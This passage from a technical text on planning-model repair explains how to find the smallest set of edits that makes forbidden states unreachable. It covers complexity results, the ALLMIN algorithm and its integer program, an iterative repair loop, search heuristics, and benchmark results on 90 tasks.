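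Behnke and Steinmetz (2024) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Stackelberg Planning and Meta-Operator Verification* that the defender's general problem, deciding whether the leader can make the follower's task unsolvable, is PSPACE-complete. Ordinary planning is also in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The main idea of the proof is to guess the leader's plan and then check whether the follower still has one. The same argument works for shielding, with a guessed set of edits in place of the leader's plan.

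The two problems differ in complexity if plans must be short, meaning polynomial in the size of the task. Ordinary planning is then NP-complete, but the defender's problem is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, because the defender must determine whether some set of fixes makes *every* attack fail. Behnke and Steinmetz conclude that, unless those two levels are the same, translating the defender's problem into a single ordinary planning task must sometimes make the plans exponentially longer.

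Particular problems can be much easier. In *Pareto-Optimal Defenses for the Web Infrastructure*, Di Tizio, Speicher and colleagues (2022) modelled the infrastructure behind 5,000 of the most popular websites, with about 2.2 million possible attacker actions. No attacker action in their model can block another, so a program can carry out every action that applies without backtracking. They found that relatively cheap measures, such as enforcing encrypted connections, could increase the share of protected visits by up to 13% and were more cost-effective than expensive changes to the internet's routing and naming systems.

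Results like this are only as reliable as the prices assigned to the measures. The interactive website *Pareto-Optimal Defensive Strategies for Securing the Web* lets visitors set their own price for each measure and see whether the best defence changes. It multiplies each price by the number of domains that adopt the measure, so a small disagreement about the price per domain can become a large one about the total.

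Some researchers still prefer a single score. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026) adds up the cost of a mobile network's architecture, the cost of its security controls and *λ* times the expected loss from an attack, where *λ* converts the loss into the same units as the costs. This produces one answer instead of a frontier, but someone has to choose *λ* first. For any finite *λ*, the best design may leave an attack possible because stopping it would cost more than the weighted loss. A shielding task doesn't permit that trade-off. Costs can help to choose among sets of edits, but only among those that make the forbidden state unreachable.

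## Computing the smallest repair from a list of plans

Once a modeller has decided which edits to allow, a program can search for the smallest set that makes the forbidden states unreachable. With the approval workflow's 28 edits, it could try every edit, then every pair, and check each with a planner. But a model with 1,000 allowed edits has more than a quadrillion sets of six, too many to check this way. ALLMIN, an algorithm by Pozanco and colleagues, instead lists every loop-free plan that reaches a forbidden state, then finds the smallest set of edits that blocks them all.

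### Listing the loop-free plans

ALLMIN leaves out plans with loops because a loop seems to add nothing. If a plan comes back to a state it has already visited, anyone can cut out the actions in between, and the shorter plan still reaches the goal. So blocking every loop-free plan ought to block the others too. (This argument has a gap, which comes up below.)

The list comes from the planner SYM-K, which *Loopless Top-K Planning* (von Tschammer, Mattmüller and Speck, 2022) adapted to generate loop-free plans. The list is finite because a loop-free plan in a task with |*S*| states has at most |*S*| − 1 actions.

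Generating all plans and discarding those with loops doesn't always work. In one standard test domain, moving a lift has a cost but getting in and out is free, so a passenger can step in and out forever without raising the plan's cost. A planner that lists plans in order of cost keeps listing these variations and never reaches plans with a higher cost. The adapted SYM-K rebuilds each plan backwards from the goal, records the states already on it, and never returns to one of them. On 2,262 competition tasks, von Tschammer and colleagues found that it produced the requested number of plans much more often than filtering did. The advantage was almost as large in domains where every action has a cost.

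Even a finite list of plans can be enormous. Suppose the bank can also send the client ten different letters, each at any time, and the model records each letter as a fact. The letters have no effect on approvals, so the workflow still has only one flaw. But every choice of letters and every order of sending them gives a different loop-free plan, so there are more than two billion plans. Pozanco and colleagues expect real systems to have only a few ways of reaching a forbidden state. Real systems may have few flaws, but they are much less likely to have few plans that reach a forbidden state. In their tests, ALLMIN coped with 32 plans per task but finished none of the Blocksworld tasks.

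In *Counting and Reasoning with Plans*, Speck, Hecher and colleagues (2025) built a tool that compiles a task's plans into a compact logical structure, which makes it possible to answer questions about trillions of plans without listing each one. ALLMIN can't use this method directly, because its second step needs a separate group of constraints for every plan.

### The linear program

The second step is a *mixed-integer linear program* (MILP). A linear program is the problem of minimising a weighted sum of variables under constraints that each compare a weighted sum of those variables with a constant. In a mixed-integer program, some of the variables must be whole numbers.

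Jha and colleagues removed whole attacks from a network, so they only had to choose at least one attack from every path. Edits to single facts are harder to handle because two edits can together block a plan that neither blocks alone. If two actions in a plan supply the same fact and an edit removes it from only one of them, the other still supplies it. The program therefore has to work out which facts are true after each step of each plan, given the chosen edits.

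The formulas below restate ALLMIN's approach in different notation from Pozanco and colleagues' and assume that no action both adds and deletes the same fact. There are three groups of variables:

- *Edit variables* record the repair. `newpre(a, f)` is 1 if the repair adds fact *f* to the preconditions of action *a*, `dropadd(a, f)` is 1 if it removes *f* from the add effects, and `newdel(a, f)` is 1 if it adds *f* to the delete effects. Any edit outside the allowed set *M* is fixed at 0.
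- *State variables* record what is true. For each plan, *s*ᵢ(*f*) is 1 if *f* is true after *i* steps.
- *Failure variables* record where a plan breaks down. For each plan, `fail`ᵢ(*f*) can be 1 only if the absence of *f* stops the plan after *i* steps.

The objective is to minimise the number of edits:

Σ `newpre(a, f)` + Σ `dropadd(a, f)` + Σ `newdel(a, f)`

If edits have prices, each variable is multiplied by its price. The state variables begin at the starting state, and each action then changes them according to its effects:

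| What the original action does to *f* | Constraints on the next state |
|---|---|
| Adds it | *s*ᵢ₊₁ ≥ 1 − `dropadd` and \|*s*ᵢ₊₁ − *s*ᵢ\| ≤ 1 − `dropadd` |
| Deletes it | *s*ᵢ₊₁ = 0 |
| Leaves it alone | *s*ᵢ₊₁ ≤ 1 − `newdel`, *s*ᵢ₊₁ ≤ *s*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ₊₁ ≥ *s*ᵢ − `newdel` |

In the first row, if the repair keeps the add effect, `dropadd` is 0, so the first constraint makes *f* true and the second doesn't restrict it. If the repair removes the add effect, `dropadd` is 1, so the first constraint doesn't restrict *f* and the second makes it keep its previous value. The second constraint is linear because its absolute value can be written as two linear inequalities. In the last row, a new delete effect makes *f* false; otherwise *f* keeps its previous value.

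The table allows a new delete effect only for facts that the action neither adds nor deletes. To also let a repair turn an add effect into a delete effect, which takes two edits, a modeller must replace the second constraint in the first row with three others: *s*ᵢ₊₁ ≤ *s*ᵢ + 1 − `dropadd`, *s*ᵢ₊₁ ≥ *s*ᵢ − `newdel`, and *s*ᵢ₊₁ ≤ 2 − `dropadd` − `newdel`.

The remaining constraints make every plan fail. Suppose the plan's next action after *i* steps is *a*:

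- If *a* already requires *f*, then `fail`ᵢ(*f*) ≤ 1 − *s*ᵢ(*f*).
- If an edit could make *a* require *f*, the same constraint applies, together with `fail`ᵢ(*f*) ≤ `newpre(a, f)`.
- After the last step *n*, each fact in the forbidden property has the constraint `fail`ₙ(*f*) ≤ 1 − *s*ₙ(*f*).
- For each plan, the failure variables must add up to at least 1.

After a failure, the state variables keep updating as if the blocked action had happened. This is harmless because the program needs only one failure per plan, and it computes the earliest failure from a state the agent would actually have reached.

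Each plan has its own state variables, but all the plans share edit variables, so a single edit can block many plans and still count as one edit.

Only the edit variables have to be whole numbers. When they are all 0 or 1, the constraints force the state variables to be 0 or 1 too, and the failure variables can total 1 only if at least one required fact is missing. This would not hold with fractional edits. If two actions in a plan need the same fact, half an edit could make that fact half true, which would count as half a failure at each action, so the total would reach 1 with only half an edit. Solvers often begin by allowing fractions, because the problem is then much easier and its answer gives a lower bound. They then pick a fractional edit, solve one version with it fixed at 0 and another with it fixed at 1, and continue until the best answer has only whole-number edits.

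### The program applied to the workflow

The approval workflow has one plan: submit, escalate, approve. That gives 28 edit variables, 18 state variables (six facts after each of three steps) and 20 failure variables. With no edits, every required fact is true when it is needed, so all the failure variables must be 0 and the plan can't fail. The smallest repair therefore has at least one edit.

One edit is enough. If `newpre(approve, under-review)` is 1, the failure variable for `under-review` at the approval step can also be 1, because escalating the case has made that fact false. But the other 16 one-edit repairs from the previous section are equally good solutions to the program, so the solver may return any of them. To find them all, the modeller can add a constraint that rules out the edit just returned, solve again, and repeat until the smallest remaining repair needs two edits.

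### A repair that leaves a way round

Pozanco and colleagues present ALLMIN as an optimal algorithm. A small task, not from their paper, shows that blocking every loop-free plan isn't always enough. Visitors to a building sign in at reception and receive a badge and a door code. Inside, a machine prints a badge for anyone who enters the code. The vault opens to anyone with both a badge and the code, and no visitor should ever get into it.

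| Action | Preconditions | Add effects |
|---|---|---|
| *a* (sign in) | none | *p* (badge), *r* (code) |
| *c* (print a badge) | *r* | *p* |
| *b* (open the vault) | *p*, *r* | the forbidden fact |

No facts are true at the start, and no action deletes anything. The only loop-free plan is *a*, *b*. A visitor can also use the machine after signing in, but they already have a badge, so this leaves the state unchanged and counts as a loop.

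Now suppose that *M* contains just two edits, removing *p* from *a* (reception stops giving out badges) and removing *p* from *c* (the machine stops printing them). Only the first edit blocks the plan *a*, *b*, so ALLMIN returns that edit alone. But a visitor can still sign in, print a badge and open the vault, which is the plan *a*, *c*, *b*. The true smallest repair therefore contains both edits.

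A loop in the original task may no longer be a loop after the repair. Printing a badge was redundant only because reception had already supplied one. Once reception stops supplying badges, printing one leads to a new state, and the plan fails without it.

Von Tschammer and colleagues warn that ignoring plans with loops can make a search incomplete if the planner is working on a simplified model that allows more than the real one. The unrepaired task likewise allows everything the repaired task allows and more, so a plan with a loop in the unrepaired task can be loop-free in the repaired one.

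New delete effects can cause the same problem. If visitors arrive with a badge and reception takes it away, they can still print another one inside. The problem can't occur if the only allowed edits are new preconditions, because these never change the state that an action produces. A plan that still works after such a repair passes through the same states as before, so it has the same loops. Removing them would leave a loop-free plan from the original list, and ALLMIN has already blocked all of those.

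After computing a repair, Pozanco and colleagues run SYM-K again on the edited task, which would catch the error in the vault example. ALLMIN then has no next step, because its list of plans was already complete. The size of its repair is still a useful lower bound, because every repair must block every plan on the list and ALLMIN finds the smallest set of edits that does so. If the second run of SYM-K proves that no plan is left, ALLMIN's repair is a smallest one.

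### Adding plans as the planner finds them

ALLMIN considers only the plans that are loop-free before anyone changes the system. Vorobeychik and Pritchard (2018), in *Plan Interdiction Games*, argue against a similar habit in computer security, where most defence consists of stopping attacks that someone has already identified. They want the defender to work out how an attacker would get round each possible defence and to choose a defence with that in mind. For shielding, this means asking the planner for new plans after each attempted repair:

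1. Start with an empty list of plans.
2. Solve the linear program to find the smallest set of edits that blocks every plan on the list. If no allowed set does, stop, because *M* contains no repair.
3. Apply the edits and ask a planner for a plan that reaches a forbidden state.
4. If the planner proves that there is none, stop and return the edits. Otherwise, add the new plan to the list and go back to step 2.

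On the vault example, the loop might run as follows:

| Round | Plans on the list | Smallest set of edits that blocks them | Planner's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | no edits | *a*, *b* |
| 2 | *a*, *b* | remove *p* from *a* | *a*, *c*, *b* |
| 3 | *a*, *b* and *a*, *c*, *b* | remove *p* from *a* and from *c* | no plan |

The linear program handles *a*, *c*, *b* without changes because it tracks the facts one step at a time, whether or not the original plan had a loop. It finds that the plan fails only if *p* is removed from both actions, since either one alone can supply it.

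To prove that the loop returns a smallest repair, let *E* be the set of edits found in some round, and let *E*\* be a smallest repair.

1. *E*\* blocks every sequence of actions that could reach a forbidden state, including every plan on the list. The linear program could therefore have chosen *E*\*, so *E* has no more edits than *E*\*.
2. If the planner proves that no plan survives *E*, then *E* is a repair, and it has no fewer edits than *E*\*. The two sets are therefore the same size.
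3. If a plan does survive *E*, it joins the list. *E* doesn't block this plan, so no later round can return *E* again. There are only 2^|*M*| possible sets, so the loop must end.

The number of edits never falls from one round to the next, because each round adds constraints and removes none. If the edits have weights, the same proof works for their total weight.

The proof also holds when actions can require a fact to be false. In the payment example from the previous section, deleting `on-hold` opened a new route to failure. ALLMIN could not list that route in advance, but the loop would find it as soon as the linear program returned that edit. The modeller only has to add the matching constraint, `fail`ᵢ(*f*) ≤ *s*ᵢ(*f*), for each fact *f* that must be false.

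### Earlier versions of the loop

*Optimal Interdiction of Attack Plans* (Letchford and Vorobeychik, 2013) uses almost the same loop to defend computer networks. An integer program chooses the defender's measures and the attacker's best reply from the attack plans known so far. A planner then looks for a better attack against those measures. If it finds one, the loop adds it to the list and runs the program again. Letchford and Vorobeychik prove that the loop ends because the number of plans is finite, and they report that it typically needs relatively few of them.

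Each of their measures removes facts from the starting state or whole actions, so an attack fails as soon as the defender removes one of its actions. This makes the blocking constraints simpler than ALLMIN's. The aim also differs, since their defender weighs the cost of the measures against the damage and may let an attack succeed if stopping it costs too much.

*Algorithms for Implicit Hitting Set Problems* (Chandrasekaran, Karp and colleagues, 2011) defined the general form of this idea, the *implicit hitting set* problem. Jha and colleagues' choice of attacks was an ordinary hitting set problem, in which each path was a set to hit. In the implicit version, there are too many sets to write down, so a program called an *oracle* takes a proposed choice and either confirms that it hits every set or returns one that it misses. One of the paper's examples is deleting the fewest points from a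 network so that no cycles remain. The network may have exponentially many cycles, but it is easy to find one that a proposed deletion has missed.

Shielding fits this form when all the edits are weakening ones. If a set of edits *E* fails to make the task unsolvable, so does every subset of *E*, because removing weakening edits can't close a route. Every repair must therefore contain at least one allowed edit from outside *E*. That single sentence can replace all the state and failure variables:

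Σ (edit variables in *M* but not in *E*) ≥ 1

This version is much simpler to program, and the planner only has to report whether a plan exists. But each constraint rules out less, because it excludes only *E* and its subsets, while a constraint built from a plan excludes every set of edits under which that plan still works. On the vault example, the simpler version always takes four planner calls, while the loop above takes at most three. The method also differs from Chandrasekaran and colleagues' definition, which requires an oracle that runs in polynomial time. No planner is guaranteed to do that for every task, so a single round may take a very long time.

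### Reducing the number of rounds

The loop can be far quicker than listing every plan. In the workflow with ten letters, if *M* contains only the original 28 edits, two planner calls replace a list of more than two billion plans. The first call returns one route to failure, and the second confirms that the edit has closed them all. The loop could be slower if *M* also contained edits that mention the letters. It might propose that staff can approve a case only after sending letter 3, and the planner would then return a plan that sends letter 3. This could waste one round for each of the ten letters.

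The number of rounds also depends on which plan the planner returns. If it had returned *a*, *c*, *b* in the first round of the vault example, the linear program would have found both edits at once and the loop would have ended a round earlier. Chandrasekaran and colleagues likewise note that the practical performance of their general method depends on which missed set the oracle returns.

Any surviving plan is enough to continue, so most rounds can use a fast planner that doesn't guarantee anything about plan length or cost. The last round needs a planner that can prove no plan of any length exists. Letchford and Vorobeychik also sped up their loop with fast planners, and they note that a poor plan from one can make the current defence look optimal when it isn't. Their exact method searches for plans within a fixed number of steps. For shielding, a search limited to 20 steps could not rule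 out a route that takes 21.

Adding one plan per round can also be too slow. In the previous section's model with a thousand independent cases, each new plan may force only one more edit, so the loop would need at least a thousand rounds. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (Ihalainen, Vandesande and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to gather several constraints in each round. The method carries over to shielding with weakening edits. When the planner finds a surviving plan, the program temporarily applies further edits that block it, then calls the planner again. It repeats this until no plan is left, then adds all the plans it found to the list.

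The edits in force at the end of such a round form a repair, though it may be larger than necessary. Its size is an upper bound on the size of the smallest repair, and the linear program gives a lower bound, so the modeller can stop when the two are equal. In the model with a thousand cases, the first round could produce a thousand plans and a repair with a thousand edits. The linear program would then show that a thousand is the minimum. If time runs out before the bounds meet, the modeller still has a safe repair and knows the maximum number of edits that a smaller one could save.

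The linear program doesn't have to find a true minimum in every round either. In Ihalainen and colleagues' method, a quick search can supply a reasonably small set in most rounds, as long as it is occasionally replaced by an exact calculation. Only the exact calculations raise the lower bound.

### Errors in the solver

Most fast integer-programming solvers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and Ihalainen and colleagues cite repeated reports of such solvers returning wrong answers. Exact solvers exist, but one comparison cited in the same paper found them slower by a factor of 8.1.

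A solver mistake can't let an unsafe repair through a shielding loop, because the planner still has to prove that the repaired task has no plan. But it can make the repair larger than necessary or leave a listed plan unblocked. In the second case, the planner might find the same plan again, and the loop might never end. Replaying every listed plan on the edited task before calling the planner catches this error with little computation. If the solver finds no repair in *M*, the modeller can check this result by applying every weakening edit in *M* at once, as the previous section described.

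None of these checks can show that a repair is as small as possible. For that, Ihalainen and colleagues use integer solvers whose proofs a separate program can verify. Their method handles problems whose variables are all 0 or 1, and ALLMIN's linear program can take that form. The proof would show that no smaller set of edits blocks the listed plans, and an unsolvability certificate would show that the chosen set blocks all other plans. The proof checker would not verify the constraints themselves, so an error in translating a plan into constraints could still make the minimum wrong.

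## Faster repair methods and the price of optimality

ALLMIN has to list every loop-free plan before it chooses any edits, and many tasks have too many plans to list. Pozanco and colleagues also tested four methods that don't need the list. Breadth-first search, depth-first search and Monte Carlo tree search build a set of edits gradually and call a planner after each step. AGA, short for *action goal achievers*, makes all its edits at once without calling a planner. It repaired every task in the tests, but often with more edits than necessary.

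### Searching through sets of edits

Researchers were already searching through changes to planning tasks for other purposes. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso, 2026) surveys work on making an agent's goal easier for an observer to recognise, or easier to hide. Programs for this try removing different sets of actions, measure the results and keep the best set. The survey places shielding at the extreme end of this work because it leaves the agent with no plan.

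A repair search tries edits to single facts instead of removing whole actions. It starts with an empty set of edits and calls a planner. If the planner returns a plan, the search looks for edits that would break that plan, adds one to the set and calls the planner again. It has found a repair when the planner proves that no plan is left.

Each new plan narrows the choice of the next edit. In the approval workflow, the plan (submit, escalate, approve) leaves 17 of the 28 weakening edits to try. The reduction is much larger in bigger models. If every plan leaves only ten edits to try, the search examines at most a million sets of six edits, however many edits *M* contains.

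The narrowing can miss repairs if it discards too many edits. Let *E* be the current set of edits and let π be a plan that still works. Every repair that contains *E* has to break π, and only edits to the actions in π can do that, so the search can ignore edits to other actions without missing a repair. A stricter filter, which keeps only the edits that break π by themselves, can miss repairs. In the previous section's vault example, the plan in which a visitor signs in, prints a badge and opens the vault still works after either of the two allowed edits alone. If the planner returns that plan first, the stricter filter leaves no edits to try, even though the two edits together are a repair.

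*Breadth-first search* checks every set of one edit, then every set of two, and so on. The first repair it finds is therefore a smallest one, unless the filter has discarded all the smallest repairs. If each plan leaves *b* edits to try and the smallest repair has *k* edits, the search may have to check about *b*ᵏ sets. With *b* = 10, that means about ten sets for a one-edit repair and a hundred billion for an eleven-edit repair.

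*Depth-first search* keeps adding edits to one set until it finds a repair or reaches a limit on the number of edits. At the limit, it goes back and tries a different edit. With good choices, a repair with eleven edits takes only twelve planner calls. But the search stops at the first repair it finds, which may contain edits that later ones made unnecessary. It also can't find repairs with more edits than the limit allows.

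### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search tries to concentrate on promising sets of edits. It stores the sets in a tree, with the empty set at the root and one more edit at each level. Every round has four steps:

1. *Selection*: the program follows the tree downwards, at each point choosing the child with the best balance between a high average score and few previous visits.
2. *Expansion*: it adds a new child, which contains one more edit.
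3. *Simulation*: in a game, the program would play on from the new position to see who wins. Here it calls the planner on the edited task and computes a score.
4. *Backpropagation*: it updates the averages of all the sets on the way back to the root.

The selection step usually adds a bonus of *c*√(ln *N* / *n*) to each child's average score, where *N* is the number of visits to the parent, *n* is the number of visits to the child, and the constant *c* controls how much the program explores.

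This works well only if the program can visit each child several times, which is impossible when there are hundreds of edits to choose from. Pozanco and colleagues therefore use *progressive widening*, which limits the number of children and raises the limit as visits accumulate. In the form given by *Unveiling Interesting Insights* (2025), a paper on using tree search for knowledge discovery, the program adds a child to state *s* when

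⌊*N*(*s*)^α⌋ ≥ the number of children *s* already has

where *N*(*s*) is the number of visits to *s*, α is between 0 and 1, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. Pozanco and colleagues set α to 0.2. A set of edits then gets its first two children almost immediately, its third on the 32nd visit and its fourth on the 243rd. Their search explores a few hundred sets at most, so it tries only two or three continuations almost everywhere in the tree.

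The score is 1 if the planner proves the task unsolvable. Otherwise it depends on the length *l* of the plan that the planner found and the time *t* it took to find it. The program rescales both to run from 0 to 1 across everything it has seen so far:

*s*ₗ = (*l* − *l*ₘᵢₙ) / (*l*ₘₐₓ − *l*ₘᵢₙ) and *s*ₜ = (*t* − *t*ₘᵢₙ) / (*t*ₘₐₓ − *t*ₘᵢₙ)

It then sorts plan lengths into ten bands and uses the time to break ties within a band:

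score = min(9, ⌊10*s*ₗ⌋) / 10 + 0.09*s*ₜ

For example, suppose the plans so far have between 4 and 14 steps and the latest has 9. Its *s*ₗ is 0.5, so the score is at least 0.5. Solving time can raise the score to at most 0.59, which is still below the next band.

The score is based on the idea that a task with longer plans and longer solving times is closer to being unsolvable. Pozanco and colleagues don't claim that this is reliable, and in some cases it isn't. In the workflow with ten optional letters, every edit that makes `approve` require one more letter adds a step to the shortest plan. Each of these edits therefore produces the longest plan so far and scores at least 0.9, even though staff can still approve escalated cases. In a model with a thousand independent cases, plan length gives no guidance because every route to failure has three steps. The shortest plan still has three steps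 after 999 useful edits.

### AGA

AGA relies on the fact that a forbidden state needs all the forbidden facts to be true together. It is enough to make one of them impossible:

1. List the forbidden facts that are not true in the starting state.
2. For each one, count the actions that add it.
3. Choose the fact with the smallest count.
4. Remove that fact from the add effects of all those actions.

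The chosen fact is false at the start, and after the edits no action can make it true, so the agent can't reach a forbidden state. AGA therefore always succeeds, however many routes to failure there are and however long they are, unless every forbidden fact is already true at the start. In that case, there is no fact to choose, and no edit to the actions could help.

AGA edits a task even if it is already safe, unless there is a forbidden fact that no action adds. The modeller should therefore first use a planner to check whether the task is safe.

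Earlier sections also gave reasons to distrust edits of this kind. In the approval workflow, one action adds `approved` and one adds `escalated`, so the counts are tied and AGA keeps whichever fact it examined first. The repaired model either contains no approvals or fails to record escalations, depending on the order of two facts in a file. The result is worse if the modeller has used a `violation` fact, because AGA then disables the actions that detect violations.

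The earlier rule against editing effects that mention a forbidden fact would prevent this, but it rules out every edit AGA can make. The same argument applies to some other facts, though. If every route to failure includes an action that requires a certain fact, and the fact isn't true at the start, removing it from every action that adds it also makes the task unsolvable. In the vault example, every route requires the door code, and visitors can get the code only from reception. Stopping reception from giving visitors the code keeps them out of the vault with one edit. AGA would instead change the vault-opening action so that it no longer let anyone in.

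### Why the smallest repair is hard to find

AGA finds a repair in a single pass through the actions, but deciding whether *k* edits are enough is much harder. Sheng and Bercher (2026) study a general version of this question in *Complexity Results for Fixing Classical Models Using LTL*. They ask whether a planning model can be repaired with at most *k* edits so that it satisfies a given set of constraints on its plans.

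They write the constraints in a form of *linear temporal logic*, a language for rules about the order of events. One of their examples requires a robot that has picked up a block not to pick up another until it has dropped the first. A *universal* constraint requires every plan to satisfy the formula. Shielding is the special case in which nothing satisfies the formula. If every plan has to satisfy it, there can't be any plans. (Sheng and Bercher ignore the empty plan, so for shielding someone must separately check that the starting state isn't already forbidden.)

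They prove that the problem with universal constraints is PSPACE-complete, like ordinary planning. The proof has two parts:

1. *It is no harder than that.* A set of edits without redundant ones has at most 3 × |*A*| × |*F*| members, where |*A*| is the number of actions and |*F*| the number of facts, so a program can write down a guess. It can then look for a plan that violates the formula by guessing one action at a time. It has to store only the current state and what the formula still requires, not the whole plan.
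2. *It is no easier.* Take any planning task, a formula that nothing satisfies and a budget of zero edits. The answer is yes exactly when the task has no plan, and deciding that is already PSPACE-complete.

The second part is a proof that shielding in particular is hard even with zero edits, because checking whether a task is already safe is as hard as planning.

Checking isn't the only difficulty. The table shows how the complexity changes with what the edits have to block:

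| What the edits must block | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Every plan on a written-out list | NP-complete |
| Every plan that fits a pattern and has at most a given number of steps | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Every plan | PSPACE-complete |

Σ₂ᵖ is one level above NP, the same level as the network defender's problem when plans must be short.

For plans on a list, a program can check a proposed repair quickly by replaying each plan. The choice of edits is what makes this problem hard. Lin and colleagues prove it by showing that any minimum hitting set problem can be rewritten as a repair problem. Suppose someone wants the fewest numbers that hit all three of the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}. The repair problem has one action with no preconditions, a fact for each number, and a starting state for each set. In each starting state, the facts for the numbers *outside* the set are true:

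| Set to hit | Facts true at the start | New preconditions that block the action |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 3, 4 | 1 or 2 |
| {2, 3} | 1, 4 | 2 or 3 |
| {3, 4} | 1, 2 | 3 or 4 |

Each negative plan consists of the one action, which must become impossible in all three starting states. A new precondition blocks the action only where the required fact is false, that is, in exactly the states whose sets contain that fact's number. Requiring facts 2 and 3 blocks all three plans, and no single precondition does. A fast method for finding the smallest repair would therefore also quickly solve minimum hitting set, the problem Jha and colleagues faced when choosing which attacks to prevent.

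A shielding task has only one starting state, but the same proof works with small changes. Three setup actions can create the three situations, and *M* can contain only the new preconditions on the final action. Every plan then has two steps, so planning is trivial, but finding the smallest repair is as hard as before. Behnke and Steinmetz found a similar gap in difficulty in their work on attackers and defenders. If every action has a single effect and only requires facts to be true, the attacker can decide in polynomial time whether a plan exists, but deciding whether the defender can make the attacker's task unsolvable is still NP-complete.

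The answer also depends on what counts as one edit. In *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning*, Gigante, Leofante and Micheli (2025) let a precondition be any logical formula. Each edit allows or forbids an action in one complete state. Forbidding `approve` in the single state that follows an escalation would repair the workflow in one edit. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of facts, so a repair may need exponentially many edits. For the problem of making all plans satisfy a rule, Gigante and colleagues prove only an upper bound on complexity, far above PSPACE. They also require at least one plan to survive, so a change that stops the agent from reaching its ordinary goal doesn't count as a solution.

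### The benchmark of 90 tasks

Worst-case results don't show how long the methods take on ordinary tasks. Pozanco and colleagues tested them on 90 tasks, allowing 1,800 seconds per task on a computer with 32 GB of memory. Forty of the tasks were synthetic, ten each with 8, 16, 32 and 64 plans, in which 40% of the plans share some steps with others. The other 50 were the ten smallest tasks from each of five standard domains: Blocksworld, Satellite, Rovers (vehicles exploring a planet), Depot (moving crates with trucks and hoists) and TPP (buying goods from several markets). A method succeeded if it returned a set of edits that made the task unsolvable.

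| Method | Synthetic tasks repaired (of 40) | Standard tasks repaired (of 50) | Total (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGA | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| ALLMIN, up to 100 plans | 40 | 9 | 49 |
| Depth-first, up to 15 edits | 20 | 23 | 43 |
| Breadth-first | 10 | 32 | 42 |
| ALLMIN, up to 10,000 plans | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 12 | 21 | 33 |
| Depth-first, up to 10 edits | 10 | 22 | 32 |
| Depth-first, up to 5 edits | 0 | 24 | 24 |
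| ALLMIN, up to 10 plans | 10 | 14 | 24 |

ALLMIN with up to 100 plans ranks second in the totals, but that ranking depends on the mix of tasks. No synthetic task has more than 64 plans, so the limit of 100 has no effect there. With the same limit, ALLMIN repaired only nine of the standard tasks, all in Blocksworld, while breadth-first search repaired 32.

### Results on the synthetic tasks

| Plans per task | Fewest edits | ALLMIN's average time | AGA's edits | AGA's average time |
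|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 1.1 s | 8 | 0.6 s |
| 16 | 11 | 5.6 s | 16 | 1.1 s |
| 32 | 21 | 68.6 s | 32 | 2.7 s |
| 64 | 40 | 1,030.8 s | 64 | 11.0 s |

On the largest tasks, ALLMIN took about 17 minutes to save 24 edits. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much work each edit takes. If each one is a change to a bank's software that somebody has to write and test, 17 minutes of computing is very little by comparison.

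AGA made 47.8% more edits than necessary on average across the four sizes, but this figure depends on how Pozanco and colleagues built the tasks. AGA used one edit per plan. The optimum at each size matches what one would get if 40% of the plans, rounded down, shared an action that a single edit could block, and each remaining plan needed its own edit. With 64 plans, that gives 1 + 39 = 40 edits. If this pattern held for any number of plans, AGA would never need more than about two-thirds more edits than the optimum. The gap could be far larger in other systems. If a thousand actions add the forbidden fact, and they all require a fact that only one action supplies, AGA makes a thousand edits when one would be enough.

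The search methods failed once repairs became too large. Breadth-first search took 134 seconds on average to find the six-edit repairs and found none of the eleven-edit ones. Depth-first search found the six-edit repairs in 2.4 seconds and the eleven-edit ones in 33 seconds, but only when its depth limit was high enough. A limit of 5 was too low for any synthetic task, 10 was enough only for the smallest, and 15 was still too low for the tasks that need 21 or 40 edits. Monte Carlo tree search repaired seven of the ten smallest tasks and five of the next ten, taking 1,340 seconds on average for those five, about 40 times as long as depth-first search.

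ALLMIN with up to 10 plans repaired all the tasks with 8 plans. It could not repair any of the larger ones, because they need at least eleven edits and blocking ten plans never takes more than ten.

### Results on the standard tasks

| Domain | Tasks repaired by breadth-first search (of 10) | Its average number of edits | Its average time | AGA's average number of edits | AGA's average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
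| Blocksworld | 10 | 1.0 | 4.1 s | 1.0 | 1.0 s |
| TPP | 8 | 1.5 | 112.8 s | 3.0 | 2.4 s |
| Rovers | 6 | 1.0 | 73.6 s | 8.5 | 2.3 s |
| Satellite | 5 | 1.4 | 178.0 s | 2.7 | 317.6 s |
| Depot | 3 | 1.0 | 296.3 s | 11.7 | 13.0 s |

The averages for breadth-first search cover only the tasks it repaired, while AGA's cover all ten, so they aren't directly comparable. On the tasks that breadth-first search repaired, AGA needed at most nine more edits. AGA's long average time in Satellite is surprising for a method that doesn't search. It probably spent most of that time preparing large tasks rather than choosing edits.

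The standard tasks have huge numbers of plans but often need only one edit, the opposite of the synthetic tasks. This suits breadth-first search, which tries single edits first. Pozanco and colleagues explain that one edit is often enough because it can remove a fact that every plan needs or add a precondition that can never be true. Some of these one-edit repairs are therefore degenerate, and a stricter *M* would probably increase the minimum number of edits and slow breadth-first search.

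On average, depth-first search found a successful repair in 36.4% less time than breadth-first search, but with 79.2% more edits. A higher limit didn't always help. In TPP, depth-first search repaired six tasks with a limit of 5 and only five with a limit of 15. This is likely because a higher limit lets the search spend longer on sets that don't lead to a repair after a bad early choice.

With its usual limit of 10,000 plans, ALLMIN repaired none of the standard tasks. It ran out of time or memory on 44 of them, according to the appendix to Pozanco and colleagues' paper. On the other six, it returned edits that left a plan open, presumably because its list of plans was incomplete. ALLMIN spent most of its time on listing plans in Depot and TPP, and on the linear program in the other three domains.

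Listing fewer plans is faster, but the resulting repair is more likely to fail. With up to 10 plans, ALLMIN finished 80 of the 90 tasks, but most of its repairs didn't work. The paper's main text reports 50 insufficient repairs, while its appendix table adds up to 56, along with 24 successes and 10 unfinished runs. With up to 100 plans, ALLMIN no longer repaired the three Depot tasks and three Satellite tasks it had repaired with up to 10, because it usually ran out of time or memory first.

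### Using the methods together

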